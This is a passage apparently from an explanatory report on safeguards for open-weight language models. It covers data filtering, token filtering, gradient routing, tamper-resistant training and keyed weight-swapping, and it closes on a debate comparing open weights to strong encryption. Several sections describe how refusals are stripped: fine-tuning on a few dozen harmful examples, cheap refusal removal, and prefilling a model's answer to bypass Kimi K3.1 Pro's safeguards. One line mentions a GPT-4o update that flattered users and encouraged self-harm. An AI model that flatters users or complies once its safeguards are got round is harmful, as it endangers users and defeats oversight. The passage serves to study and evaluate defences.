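The group also tried using the word list alone, discarding every document with two or more of its terms. In a test on labelled documents, the list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. The classifier flags fewer harmless documents. Even so, the researchers set its cut-off at a score of about 0.01, because they preferred losing useful text to letting hazardous text through.

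The classifier discarded, among other things, a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that ended early because of COVID-19, a news story about oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting code from reverse engineering. A model can easily do without those. But the classifier also discarded papers on Crohn's disease and hepatitis B, the kind of useful text most likely to resemble the hazardous material.

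### What the filtered models knew

The table compares an unfiltered model with two filtered ones. In the main stage of training, the word list alone removed 8.4% of the documents for both filtered models. A shorter second stage contained more scientific papers. In that stage, the list alone removed 9.4% of the documents for one model, and the list and classifier together removed 5.0% for the other.

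O'Brien and colleagues had to fix the WMDP biology test before using it, because a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer. They dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly without seeing the question text. They also ran a second version that measured the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own, without showing it the four answers together. Guessing would score 25% in every column.

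| Filter | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | General exam questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Word list in both stages | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Word list, then list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

When the options were hidden, the model trained on data filtered with only the word list did no better than guessing. When they were shown, both filtered models did better than guessing, perhaps because they could rule out implausible answers. If we count only the part of each score above the 25% expected from guessing, the filter with the classifier removed about half of the hazardous knowledge on one test and 84% on the other. It lowered the score on general questions by almost nothing, so it is far above the line s = 1 − u. The word list alone lowered the part of the general score above guessing by about 9%,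 although this difference of 1.7 points could be chance.

These scores don't show how much less useful the filter would make a model to a virologist. The group tested knowledge of useful biology separately, but left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with the hazardous questions. The unfiltered model was also weak at biology. It scored 53% on the original test, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, so the filter had less knowledge to remove than it would in a commercial model.

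### Teaching the missing material later

The main advantage of filtering was that it was harder to undo than circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations when it reads hazardous text. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology papers, for up to 10,000 steps, and estimated that the filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as the models protected by circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge at all.

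But 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the text in the original training, and the attack took 17 hours on two specialised chips, which would cost $136 if each chip rented for $4 an hour. The group acknowledges that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could almost certainly run thousands. It expects that finding good text to train on would be harder, and might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help, though that estimate is uncertain. The papers in this experiment were already published, so an attacker would need the expertise to choose them more than the means to produce them. Material closer to a real weapon would be harder to obtain.

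The researchers also tried to protect the model by teaching it false biology. They had Claude rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and mixed these versions into the second stage of training. This made the model slightly slower to learn the real material on one test, but on others it often raised the model's scores on hazardous knowledge. They suspect the false papers still made the model familiar with the vocabulary, which helped it guess.

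### Supplying the text at the time of use

If a user pastes in a paper on a dangerous virus, a filtered model can still use its general skills to explain it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the abstract came with the question. Adding circuit breaking made them fail even when they were given the abstract, but an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text defeated all the defences.

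This weakness matters less if users have to find the paper themselves. Someone who can find the right abstract could read it without a model, so the model may help little. The weakness matters more if the model can search for papers itself and combine findings from dozens of them, which would take a novice a long time.

A filtered model can still use sensitive material it is given, and the provider of a hosted model could make use of this. It could train one filtered model for everyone and connect it to a database of sensitive papers only when a vetted scientist is using it. The scientist would get much of the missing knowledge back, while other users would have to find the papers themselves. An open-weight developer can't limit this to vetted users, because anyone can attach a database to a downloaded model.

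### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter keeps or discards whole documents. Suppose a long history of a port city includes one paragraph on treating cholera. A developer who wants to remove medical content must either discard the whole history or keep the paragraph. Models can learn a surprising amount from small passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

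Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing individual tokens. Their models were too small to have dangerous skills, so they used medicine as a stand-in for the harmful subject and biology as the useful subject close to it. To identify medical tokens, they started with a tool that breaks a language model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable subjects. They found 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to adjacent tokens with weaker medical activations, so that it covered a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

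Running that tool on all the training text would have taken too much computation, so Rathi and Radford used its labels to train a small classifier. The classifier reads the text on both sides of each token, because "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program. They then filtered the medical tokens in two ways. With loss masking, the model reads the medical words but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical word with a blank marker, so the model never sees it.

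The researchers compared the methods by measuring each model's loss, which is higher when the model is worse at predicting the next token. A good filter gives a high loss on medical articles (the forget loss) and a low loss on biology and other articles (the retain loss). They varied how much text each filter removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens. For any given loss on medical articles, filtering tokens raised the loss on biology articles less than filtering documents did.

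They also trained models of different sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and found that filtering worked better as the models grew. The largest model trained with token removal did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores but did not noticeably affect their scores in other sciences or the humanities. When the models wrote answers to common health questions, those trained with token filtering were about ten times less correct. One wrote, for example, that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

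This is good evidence that filtering can separate one large field from its neighbour, but the researchers tested no model with more than 1.8 billion weights. They warn that the trend could reverse in much bigger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through. Even in small models, the filter became much less effective when Rathi and Radford slightly increased the number of labelling errors by changing labels at random. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but then the model gets worse at everything.

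Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning results are less encouraging for document filters than those of O'Brien and colleagues. They retrained their largest models on medical text until the models matched the unfiltered one. Undoing token removal took 13 times as much text as undoing unlearning with RMU, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. The two teams used different measures and unlearning methods, so their results don't contradict each other. Rathi and Radford also chose the most effective training speed for attacking each model, which an attacker with the weights could do too. Whichever method protected them, larger models needed less retraining in proportion to their original training, and RMU's protection weakened fastest as models grew.

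### Refusing questions about an unknown subject

Lee, Han and Yun, who developed Token Inoculation, argued that a model needs to know hazardous answers to refuse the right questions. But Rathi and Radford got a different result when they trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused held-out health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it did not refuse noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

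Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That is enough to separate medicine from everything else but not to make finer distinctions, and their filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease. Lee, Han and Yun needed a finer distinction, between hazardous and ordinary virology, so both findings could be right. A developer who filters out a whole field may get a model that accurately refuses questions in that field and answers others, but should not expect it to judge which questions within the field are safe.

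### Confining knowledge to part of the network

Filtering produces a model without the dangerous knowledge, but a developer may want a second version that has it for vetted users. Rathi and Radford suggest training the filtered version first and then teaching it the missing material. They found that most of the effect of filtering comes early in training, so adding the material later would cost much less than training a second model from scratch.

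Another approach is to train one network and store the dangerous knowledge in weights that the developer can delete. During ordinary training, each example adjusts weights throughout the network. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments, so a paper labelled as virology might change only one small block of weights, while a cookery book changes the rest. After training, the developer deletes the virology block and publishes what remains. Selective gradient masking is a variant that sets the unwanted adjustments to zero.

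Gradient routing may handle labelling mistakes better than filtering does. If a data filter misses a virology paper, the whole network can learn from it. With gradient routing, an unlabelled virology paper may still activate the virology block, because that block already handles similar text, and much of the new knowledge may end up there. Rathi and Radford say the method can, in principle, tolerate bad labels in this way. A provider could keep the block in a hosted model for vetted scientists, but an open-weight developer would have to delete it before publishing the weights. Deleting it would also harm other skills if the useful parts of biology had come to depend on the block.

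### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger model in October 2026, when it turned Kimi K3 into Kimi K3.1 Pro with extra training. The model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws during this training. Maier explains that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both for the public release and kept the ordinary coding tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to "release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

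Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code that the model chooses. A version trained on the uncut data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. On the same test, Kimi K3 scored 33.3% and V4.1-Flash, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

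Filtering removed 9.5 of the 90.5 points, so s is roughly 0.10. The extra training had added 57 points since Kimi K3, and filtering removed only a sixth of that gain.

The result looks better if H counts only uplift. The model would have beaten DeepSeek's by 4.8 points without the cuts, but it scored 4.7 points lower with them, so on average it gave attackers no more help with these tasks than a model they could already use. It might still solve particular tasks that DeepSeek's model can't. Counting only uplift also makes the result depend on what competitors have released, so two companies could each justify a dangerous model by pointing to the other's.

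Moonshot has not published the test, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. The test also seems easier than ExploitBench. Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, where the goal is arbitrary code execution, but it never achieved that on ExploitBench in the joint British and American assessment. A score of 81% on Moonshot's test therefore doesn't mean that K3.1 Pro would match the best closed models on ExploitBench.

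It is harder to judge how much the cuts reduced the model's ability to do useful work. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The model clearly still programs well, but working out u would require the score of the version without the cuts. It would also require a test of finding and patching flaws, because the removed data may have taught defensive skills as well.

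These figures also don't show how much of the missing 9.5 points fine-tuning would restore. After the release of the weights on November 4, an outside test examined the model's refusals instead. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model gave harmful help in response to 0.3% of direct requests, but up to 99.4% when the testers wrote the opening of its answer. Filtering can't fail in that way, because a prompt that gets past a refusal doesn't supply a skill the model never learned.

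### Why facts are easier to leave out than skills

Kimi K3.1 Pro is only a partial test of filtering, because Moonshot started from Kimi K3, which had already finished its first stage of training. The data from that stage may have included a great deal about hacking. Still, removing the security data afterward left most of the improvement since Kimi K3 intact, which suggests that the improvement came largely from better general programming.

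An example with invented numbers shows why this is a problem for filters. Suppose 200 documents in the training data explain how to grow a certain virus. A filter that catches 98% of them leaves four, and the model may never learn the method. Now suppose the model learns to write exploits from 200,000 documents about hacking and 10 million about ordinary programming. Even a filter that removes every hacking document leaves the 10 million, which the model needs for ordinary coding and can use to work out much of what the hacking documents would have taught it.

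Filtering is also poor at preventing bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested a model whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of its training data. It was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than an unfiltered model, and it was easier to corrupt with a series of bad examples in the prompt. The researchers suggest that filtering works against precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not against behaviour that requires no special knowledge, such as being rude or agreeing to a harmful request.

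Filtering has had mixed results even for scientific knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt was ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed, which makes it hard to work out why some attempts succeed and others fail. Casper and colleagues also find that removing data on a whole scientific field seems to give more lasting protection than removing a niche topic. This may be because a model that knows the surrounding field needs only a little extra text to fill a small gap. If so, removing only the most dangerous facts keeps nearly all of the useful biology but leaves a gap that is easy to fill. A developer can get a more durable safeguard by removing the surrounding field too, but that makes the model less useful to the biologists who work in it.

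## What fine-tuning does to safeguards in open-weight models

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can change any of its weights, usually by fine-tuning. Refusal training, unlearning and data filtering all shape the weights before release, so the downloaded model includes their effects. The harder these effects are to reverse, the longer they keep harm separate from benefit.

### What the holder of the weights controls

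A customer of a hosted model sends and receives text. Someone who holds the weights can also read the model's internal activations, retrain it, connect it to any database, and repeat a failed attempt thousands of times with nobody watching. They can then share the altered copy.

Most of Fable 5's safeguards work because users can reach the model only through Anthropic's computers. An open-weight developer can publish a classifier alongside its model, but Casper and colleagues point out that users can trivially disable it. Identity checks, logs and account bans also need a provider, so they don't apply to anyone who runs the model privately.

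The developer also loses the chance to correct a mistake once people have downloaded the weights. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model it hosts, after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, which people were soon downloading more than 3 million times a month.

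Some control remains because the largest models need more hardware than most people own. Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion weights, so an individual will usually have to use it through a hosting company, which can add filters and close accounts. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article on how terrorists could misuse AI, calls this a logistics barrier, not a safety property. The barrier lasts until someone offers an altered copy as an online service from a country that tolerates such services.

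The remaining safeguards are trained refusals and the knowledge gaps left by unlearning or filtering, both of which are in the weights. Only one person has to undo them, because everyone else can download the result. If, hypothetically, undoing them costs $30,000 and 1,000 people download the result, the cost is $30 per person. Casper and colleagues report that there are already thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. For an open-weight model, c is therefore the cost to the first person who is able to undo the safeguard and willing to share the result.

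### Why refusals are shallow

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so undoing it only requires changing which answer the model is more likely to give. That takes far less training than teaching the model chemistry or programming. Refusals can depend heavily on the first few words of the answer. In the outside test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, writing those words for the model could be enough to get past almost all its refusals.

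Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much ability such refusals hold back. They tested Meta's Llama-3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, before and after removing the safeguards. They counted how often each model complied with 283 dangerous questions about biological weapons, and also gave it the WMDP biology test, whose questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. Multiplying the two results gives a rough estimate of usable dangerous capability. The "safety gap" is this estimate for the model without safeguards minus the estimate for the original, or H₀ − H in the notation used earlier.

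The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous questions, and those with their safeguards removed complied with up to 95%. One removal method was fine-tuning on only 51 examples. Scores on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, barely changed, so the refusals had hidden the models' knowledge without reducing it.

Those scores rose with size, from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest. With their safeguards stripped, the two models would have usable capabilities of 0.52 and 0.81 at 95% compliance, compared with 0.03 and 0.04 for the originals at 5% compliance. A developer who tested only the originals would see almost no difference between them, although the larger one is considerably more dangerous once stripped. The real gap is probably greater, because guessing alone earns 25% on WMDP. Counting only the part of each score above guessing,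 the stripped figures become 0.38 and 0.76, which gives the larger model twice the usable capability of the smaller.

The estimate assumes that a model can answer dangerous questions as accurately as the harmless ones on WMDP, which may not be true. Fine-tuning also typically lowered the models' accuracy on trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though larger models lost less and another method of removing safeguards caused almost no loss. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same growth with size in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, but they caution that two model families are too few to establish a general rule.

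People also sometimes weaken refusals by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless data. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its radiology reports, for example, could publish a version that answers questions the original refused.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. OpenAI first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

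They then trained it further on biology tasks and web browsing. Its scores rose on many biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored below o3, a hosted OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own tests. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it averaged about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points more than an open-weight model from DeepSeek.

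Further training hardly helped in cybersecurity. The researchers used 264 problems from hacking competitions, and the model's scores on the harder problems rose by no more than chance could explain. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. This is further evidence that cyber skills depend on general ability, which an attacker can't easily add by fine-tuning. But it also means an open-weight model with better general ability will be more dangerous even before anyone alters it.

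OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that even the altered model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues judged the added risk small because another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. This conclusion did not depend on the safeguards, since the researchers had removed them. The release looked acceptable because H₀ was low, and that argument gets weaker as models improve. The researchers also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level.

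The tests help to explain why filtering did so little for gpt-oss. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a hosted model whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way, and found no sign that gpt-oss had less knowledge of biology. Halving a dataset is mild compared with the filter O'Brien and colleagues used, which they designed to leave almost no hazardous text. The OpenAI team did not try putting back the documents it had filtered out, though it says doing so might have made the altered model more capable.

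### Cheaper attacks on newer models

Researchers have since removed refusals from larger models for much less than a million dollars. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports an April 2026 study of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. An expert cut the model's refusals on standard tests from 100% to 5% with about ten hours of work and less than $500 of computing. *Guardrails Under Test* cites an older result in which refusals fell to about 1% in a model with 70 billion weights, for less than $200. Researchers have also removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights, so size has not been much protection so far.

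The article also reports a pilot study by Tech Against Terrorism, which sent 27 models requests for help with terrorism. The two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across the whole study, models fully refused only 57% of the time, and compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the request claimed a research purpose instead of a harmful one. On requests like these, s is well below 1 even for models whose weights no one has modified.

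Developers rarely publish tests of hostile fine-tuning on their own models. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make hostile fine-tuning fail. In a common version, software simulates an attack during training by fine-tuning a temporary copy of the model on harmful examples and measuring how much the copy learns. It then adjusts the original model so that the same attack would work less well, and repeats this many times. Gradient Sealing has the same aim.

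The developer has to choose which attacks to simulate, and Casper and colleagues note that each method so far has trained against a narrow class of them. An attacker can do something else, such as train on different data or at a different speed, or alter the weights without any training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested five of these defences and found that they remain brittle.

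Broader testing gives a similar result. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, and the defences that developers add late in training mostly failed. Ordinary late-stage training seemed to make one of two model families, Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, more resistant to tampering and the other less, so a developer can't assume that a result for one family applies to another.

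Some defences withstand several rounds of fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues find that these tend to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency. Encryption has a far better trade-off, because each extra bit in a key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none to the user's. No published method of tamper-resistant training makes an attacker's work so much harder with so little loss to the user.

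### A secret key that rearranges the weights

With refusals, unlearning and filtering, everyone who downloads a model gets the same version, including vetted scientists who need the missing knowledge. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues propose a Tiered Language Model, a file that works differently for people who have a secret key, in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026).

The key is a list of weights to swap. Suppose a calculating unit has weights 3 and 5 and receives the inputs 1 and 2. It produces 3 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 13. Swapping the weights changes the result to 5 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 11, even though the file still contains the same numbers. In a Tiered Language Model, the key swaps whole groups of weights between layers, rearranging about 5% of the total.

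Swapping weights in an ordinary model would only break it, so the developer has to train both arrangements from the beginning. In the first stage, the developer trains both on public text, but only the keyed arrangement's training changes the swappable 5% of weights. The public arrangement's training can change only the other 95%, so that arrangement comes to rely on them. In the second stage, the developer freezes that 95% and trains the swappable weights on the private material, using the keyed arrangement. A penalty discourages changes to the public arrangement's behavior.

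The researchers built models with 180 million and 650 million weights. They used harmless material in place of dangerous knowledge.

| Model | Private material | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650M | 4 billion tokens of Spanish | Spanish improves steadily, English stays stable | No gain in Spanish, no loss in English |
| 650M | Examples of following instructions | Win rate rises from about 50% to over 85% | Win rate falls to about 15% |
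| 180M | Facts about 400 invented people | Recalls all of them | Recalls none |

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which an AI judge preferred the model's answer. The researchers also built a 180M model with three keys, which unlocked German, then Turkish as well, then Spanish too. If training uses the keyed arrangement on one step in 20, the method adds only about 5% to the computing required. In a separate comparison, the 180M model needed about 6% more training steps to match an ordinary model on public text. So u is close to 1 for users without the key.

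El Feghali and colleagues tried three attacks on the 180M model. They first fine-tuned the public arrangement on half of the invented people and tested it on the other half. It produced none of the private facts about them, even after 100 passes through the data. In a similar test, Deeb and Roger recovered most of the information that unlearning had hidden. This comparison makes the new method look better than it should, because its private facts came from fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found such facts easier to remove than facts from a model's original training.

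The researchers then applied only parts of the key, and recall stayed near zero until more than 90% of the swaps were correct. Finally, they looked for traces in the sizes of the weights. The sizes partly revealed which weights the key moves, but not where it moves them.

Unlike the Advanced Encryption Standard, the Tiered Language Model has not yet faced years of attacks by outsiders. It dates from June 2026, and these three attacks came from its own designers, who offer no proof of security. They acknowledge that an attacker with more computing power might search for the swaps systematically or combine several clues. They also don't know whether the separation would hold in larger models, and Kimi K3 has about 4,300 times as many weights as the larger of their two models. No one has yet tried to lock away a skill such as exploit-writing. If the public arrangement programs well, users might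 be able to get much of that skill from it without the key.

Even a perfect lock would hide only what the model's weights already contain. An attacker with enough Spanish text could still teach the model Spanish by fine-tuning the public arrangement of those weights. So for someone without the key, a tiered model can be no harder to teach than a model that never saw the locked material.

The key is also a weak point. For a model with 100 billion weights, the key would take up about 266 kilobytes, small enough to send by email. If one vetted scientist leaked it, it would unlock every copy of that model, and the developer could not change the lock on copies already downloaded. Abelson and colleagues objected to key escrow for much the same reason.

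### Comparing the defences

The table shows these results alongside those for unlearning and filtering. The studies used different models and tests, so small differences between rows mean little. The values of s apply before anyone alters the weights.

| Defence | s | u | c | Tested against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | About 0.95 for most Llama-3 models | 0.60 in a test on Qwen2.5 | Under $500 for Kimi K2.5 | Fine-tuning and other changes to the weights |
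| Unlearning (RMU) | At least 0.71 | 0.91 | Often dozens of training steps | Fine-tuning on hazardous or related text |
| Tamper-resistant training | Varies by method | Often much lower when the defence holds | Several hundred steps at best | Fine-tuning by outside researchers |
| Filtering, hazardous biology | 0.5 to 0.84 | Close to 1 on general questions | About $136 of computing, plus perhaps tens of thousands of dollars to find the text | Up to 10,000 steps on hazardous papers |
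| Filtering, exploit-writing (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | About 0.10 | Unknown | Unknown | No published attempt to restore the skill |
| Tiered Language Model | 1.00 on invented facts | Close to 1 | Unknown | Three attacks by its designers |

Fine-tuning almost completely removes the separation that refusals create between harmful and beneficial uses. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that people have stripped the refusals from large open-weight models within days of release. The effects of unlearning harmful knowledge usually last only slightly longer.

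Filtering training data makes the separation of harm from benefit more expensive to undo when the filter removes specialised knowledge, such as how to produce a particular virus. The training itself is cheap, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle finding the data would be. A cost of tens of thousands of dollars would deter most individuals but not a government or a well-funded group. The filter on Kimi K3.1 Pro removed so little about writing exploits that fine-tuning has hardly any separation to undo there.

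### How far open models trail closed ones

Safeguards on a hosted model can last longer, but they matter much less once an open-weight model can do the same work. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months in cybersecurity, which is shorter than the six to ten months it measured for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, each attempted five times. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February. The higher figure comes from the simulated attack on a company network, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer tests of that kind. Safeguards hardly affected the results. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some tasks, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals.

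The open models were also cheaper to run. A full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. Attackers may be able to afford many more attempts once an open model catches up.

AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match the large improvements that closed models made in April. That month, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the network attack. The open model Kimi K3 completed it once in July, only three months later, but by then the most capable closed models were succeeding six or seven times out of ten.

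Closed models have since moved further ahead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A lag of a few months can therefore still make a large difference to what attackers can do.

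When an open-weight model does reach that level, its release will be permanent. AISI points out that the developer can no longer monitor users, restrict access or withdraw the model. Copies of the model also keep their original safeguards even as attacks improve. By contrast, Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 within three weeks of the order to suspend it.

Developers therefore have to find problems before they publish the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest widening access in stages, so that developers can watch how people use a model and change their plans. For 11 days, Moonshot offered Kimi K3 only as a hosted model. On July 23, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests. Moonshot published the weights four days later, as planned.

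## Does the case for strong encryption carry over to open model weights?

A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of the safeguards a hosted provider can use, so people who favour publication need a reason to accept the harm that may follow, and many take one from the encryption debate. Van Valkenburgh and colleagues describe open AI, strong encryption and cryptocurrency as parts of one fight over whether people may use lawful technology that has no built-in point of government control.

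### The advocates' argument

Van Valkenburgh and colleagues accept that such tools will help criminals as well as dissidents, but they would still allow them. Because people are fallible, they think giving a government or company advance control over everyone's tools is more dangerous than living with some criminal gangs. They would instead punish crimes after people commit them. They also point to the Clipper Chip. Criminals and hostile states were never going to choose encryption that the US government could open, so the chip would have exposed only the people who obeyed. They think AI safeguards that bind defenders but not attackers have the same effect.

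Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argues that attackers already use AI agents and ignore guardrails, so defenders need the same abilities (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). He says open models are the fastest way to get those abilities to everyone, not just the biggest companies. He argues from experience, because hosted models had refused to help his staff investigate a break-in. His business is built on open models, but many others share his position. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a neutral Astral Codex Ten blog post, reports that more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, back an open letter in support.

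The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can remove the harm without removing the benefit.
2. The benefit is larger than the harm.
3. Determined wrongdoers will get the tool anyway.
4. So restricting it mainly hurts people who obey the law.

These steps contain two separate arguments, and a supporter of open weights could rely on either one alone. The first is that if a tool's harm and benefit can't be separated, and the benefit is greater, a government should leave the tool alone even if a ban would work perfectly. The second is that if wrongdoers will get the tool anyway, a ban achieves little, even if the tool does more harm than good. In the notation used earlier, s stays near 0 while u falls.

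### Can anyone remove only the harm?

The claim that harm and benefit are inseparable holds up well as a practical judgement for encrypted messages, but less well for seized phones. It is often false for hosted models, since Fable 5's classifiers blocked hacking in Anthropic's tests and interrupted few sessions.

A developer can separate harm from benefit before releasing open weights but can't stop other people from undoing that work. Refusals are easy to remove, gaps in a model's knowledge of specialist biology are harder to fill, and the one large attempt to filter out exploit-writing removed very little. The premise that harm can't be separated from benefit is therefore close to true for the cyber skills of open models and doubtful for specialist biology.

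Delangue would object that hosted models don't separate harm from benefit either, if their filters can't distinguish an investigator from an intruder. He told Forlini that a company in the middle of an incident can't have its tools refuse to examine malicious code, or have its account flagged.

Vetting can help hosted models separate defenders from attackers, but mainly for defenders who have prepared. Anthropic's Defense tier now covers incident response, and the company aims to decide on applications within two days. But the intruders spread through Hugging Face's servers in a weekend, so a company that applied after discovering a break-in might get its answer too late. A company that had applied in advance would be ready, unless a government had suspended the model, as happened in June 2026.

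### Is the benefit larger?

Encryption has decades of evidence in its favour. It protects payments and private messages every day. It also blocks some investigations, but societies have long lived with that loss.

Open-weight models have a shorter record than strong encryption. AISI warns about their dangers but also describes their benefits well. A provider can't alter or discontinue a model that people run themselves, and some safety research requires the weights, including work by AISI's own staff. Open models can also be much cheaper. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro cost $0.28 on hacking tasks that both solved every time. The lower price is available to criminals as well as to schools checking their own websites.

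Critics can object that most of these users would benefit from a hosted model too. The contribution of open weights should therefore be measured by what they add to hosted access. For a translator who could use the same model through its developer's website, publication adds only privacy, a lower price, the freedom to adapt the model and the assurance that nobody will take it away.

Some users, though, can't use a model at all without the extras. A hospital may be forbidden to send patients' records to another company. Van Valkenburgh and colleagues add that foreign businesses don't want to depend on American models that the US government can cut off. They cite a diplomatic cable, reported by Reuters, in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked US diplomats to play down fears of AI "kill switches".

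Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has argued that open models are safer than closed ones because many people can inspect and improve them, as they do with open-source software such as Linux. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) finds this only partly convincing. Outsiders can test an open-weight model and may find flaws that its developer missed. But they usually lack the training data, so they can't trace a flaw to its source or rebuild the model without it. They can also remove a safeguard much more easily than they can add a lasting one.

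David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute thinks the comparison with open-source software misses the main danger, which is deliberate misuse rather than bugs. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, he disputes Zuckerberg's claim that spreading powerful AI widely would create a safe balance of power. Cold War strategists struggled to find a stable balance between two nuclear powers, and nobody knows whether one exists among 8.3 billion people with powerful AI. Even if one does, the world might suffer severe cyberattacks before reaching it. Wroe also rejects the idea that the only alternative to open release is authoritarian control, since elected governments can regulate access.

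This is a strong objection to assuming that a balance will appear, but it doesn't show that today's open models do more harm than good. Their benefits are visible, and public evidence shows no obvious surge in cyberattacks. But that record doesn't justify releasing much stronger models.

### Will wrongdoers get it anyway?

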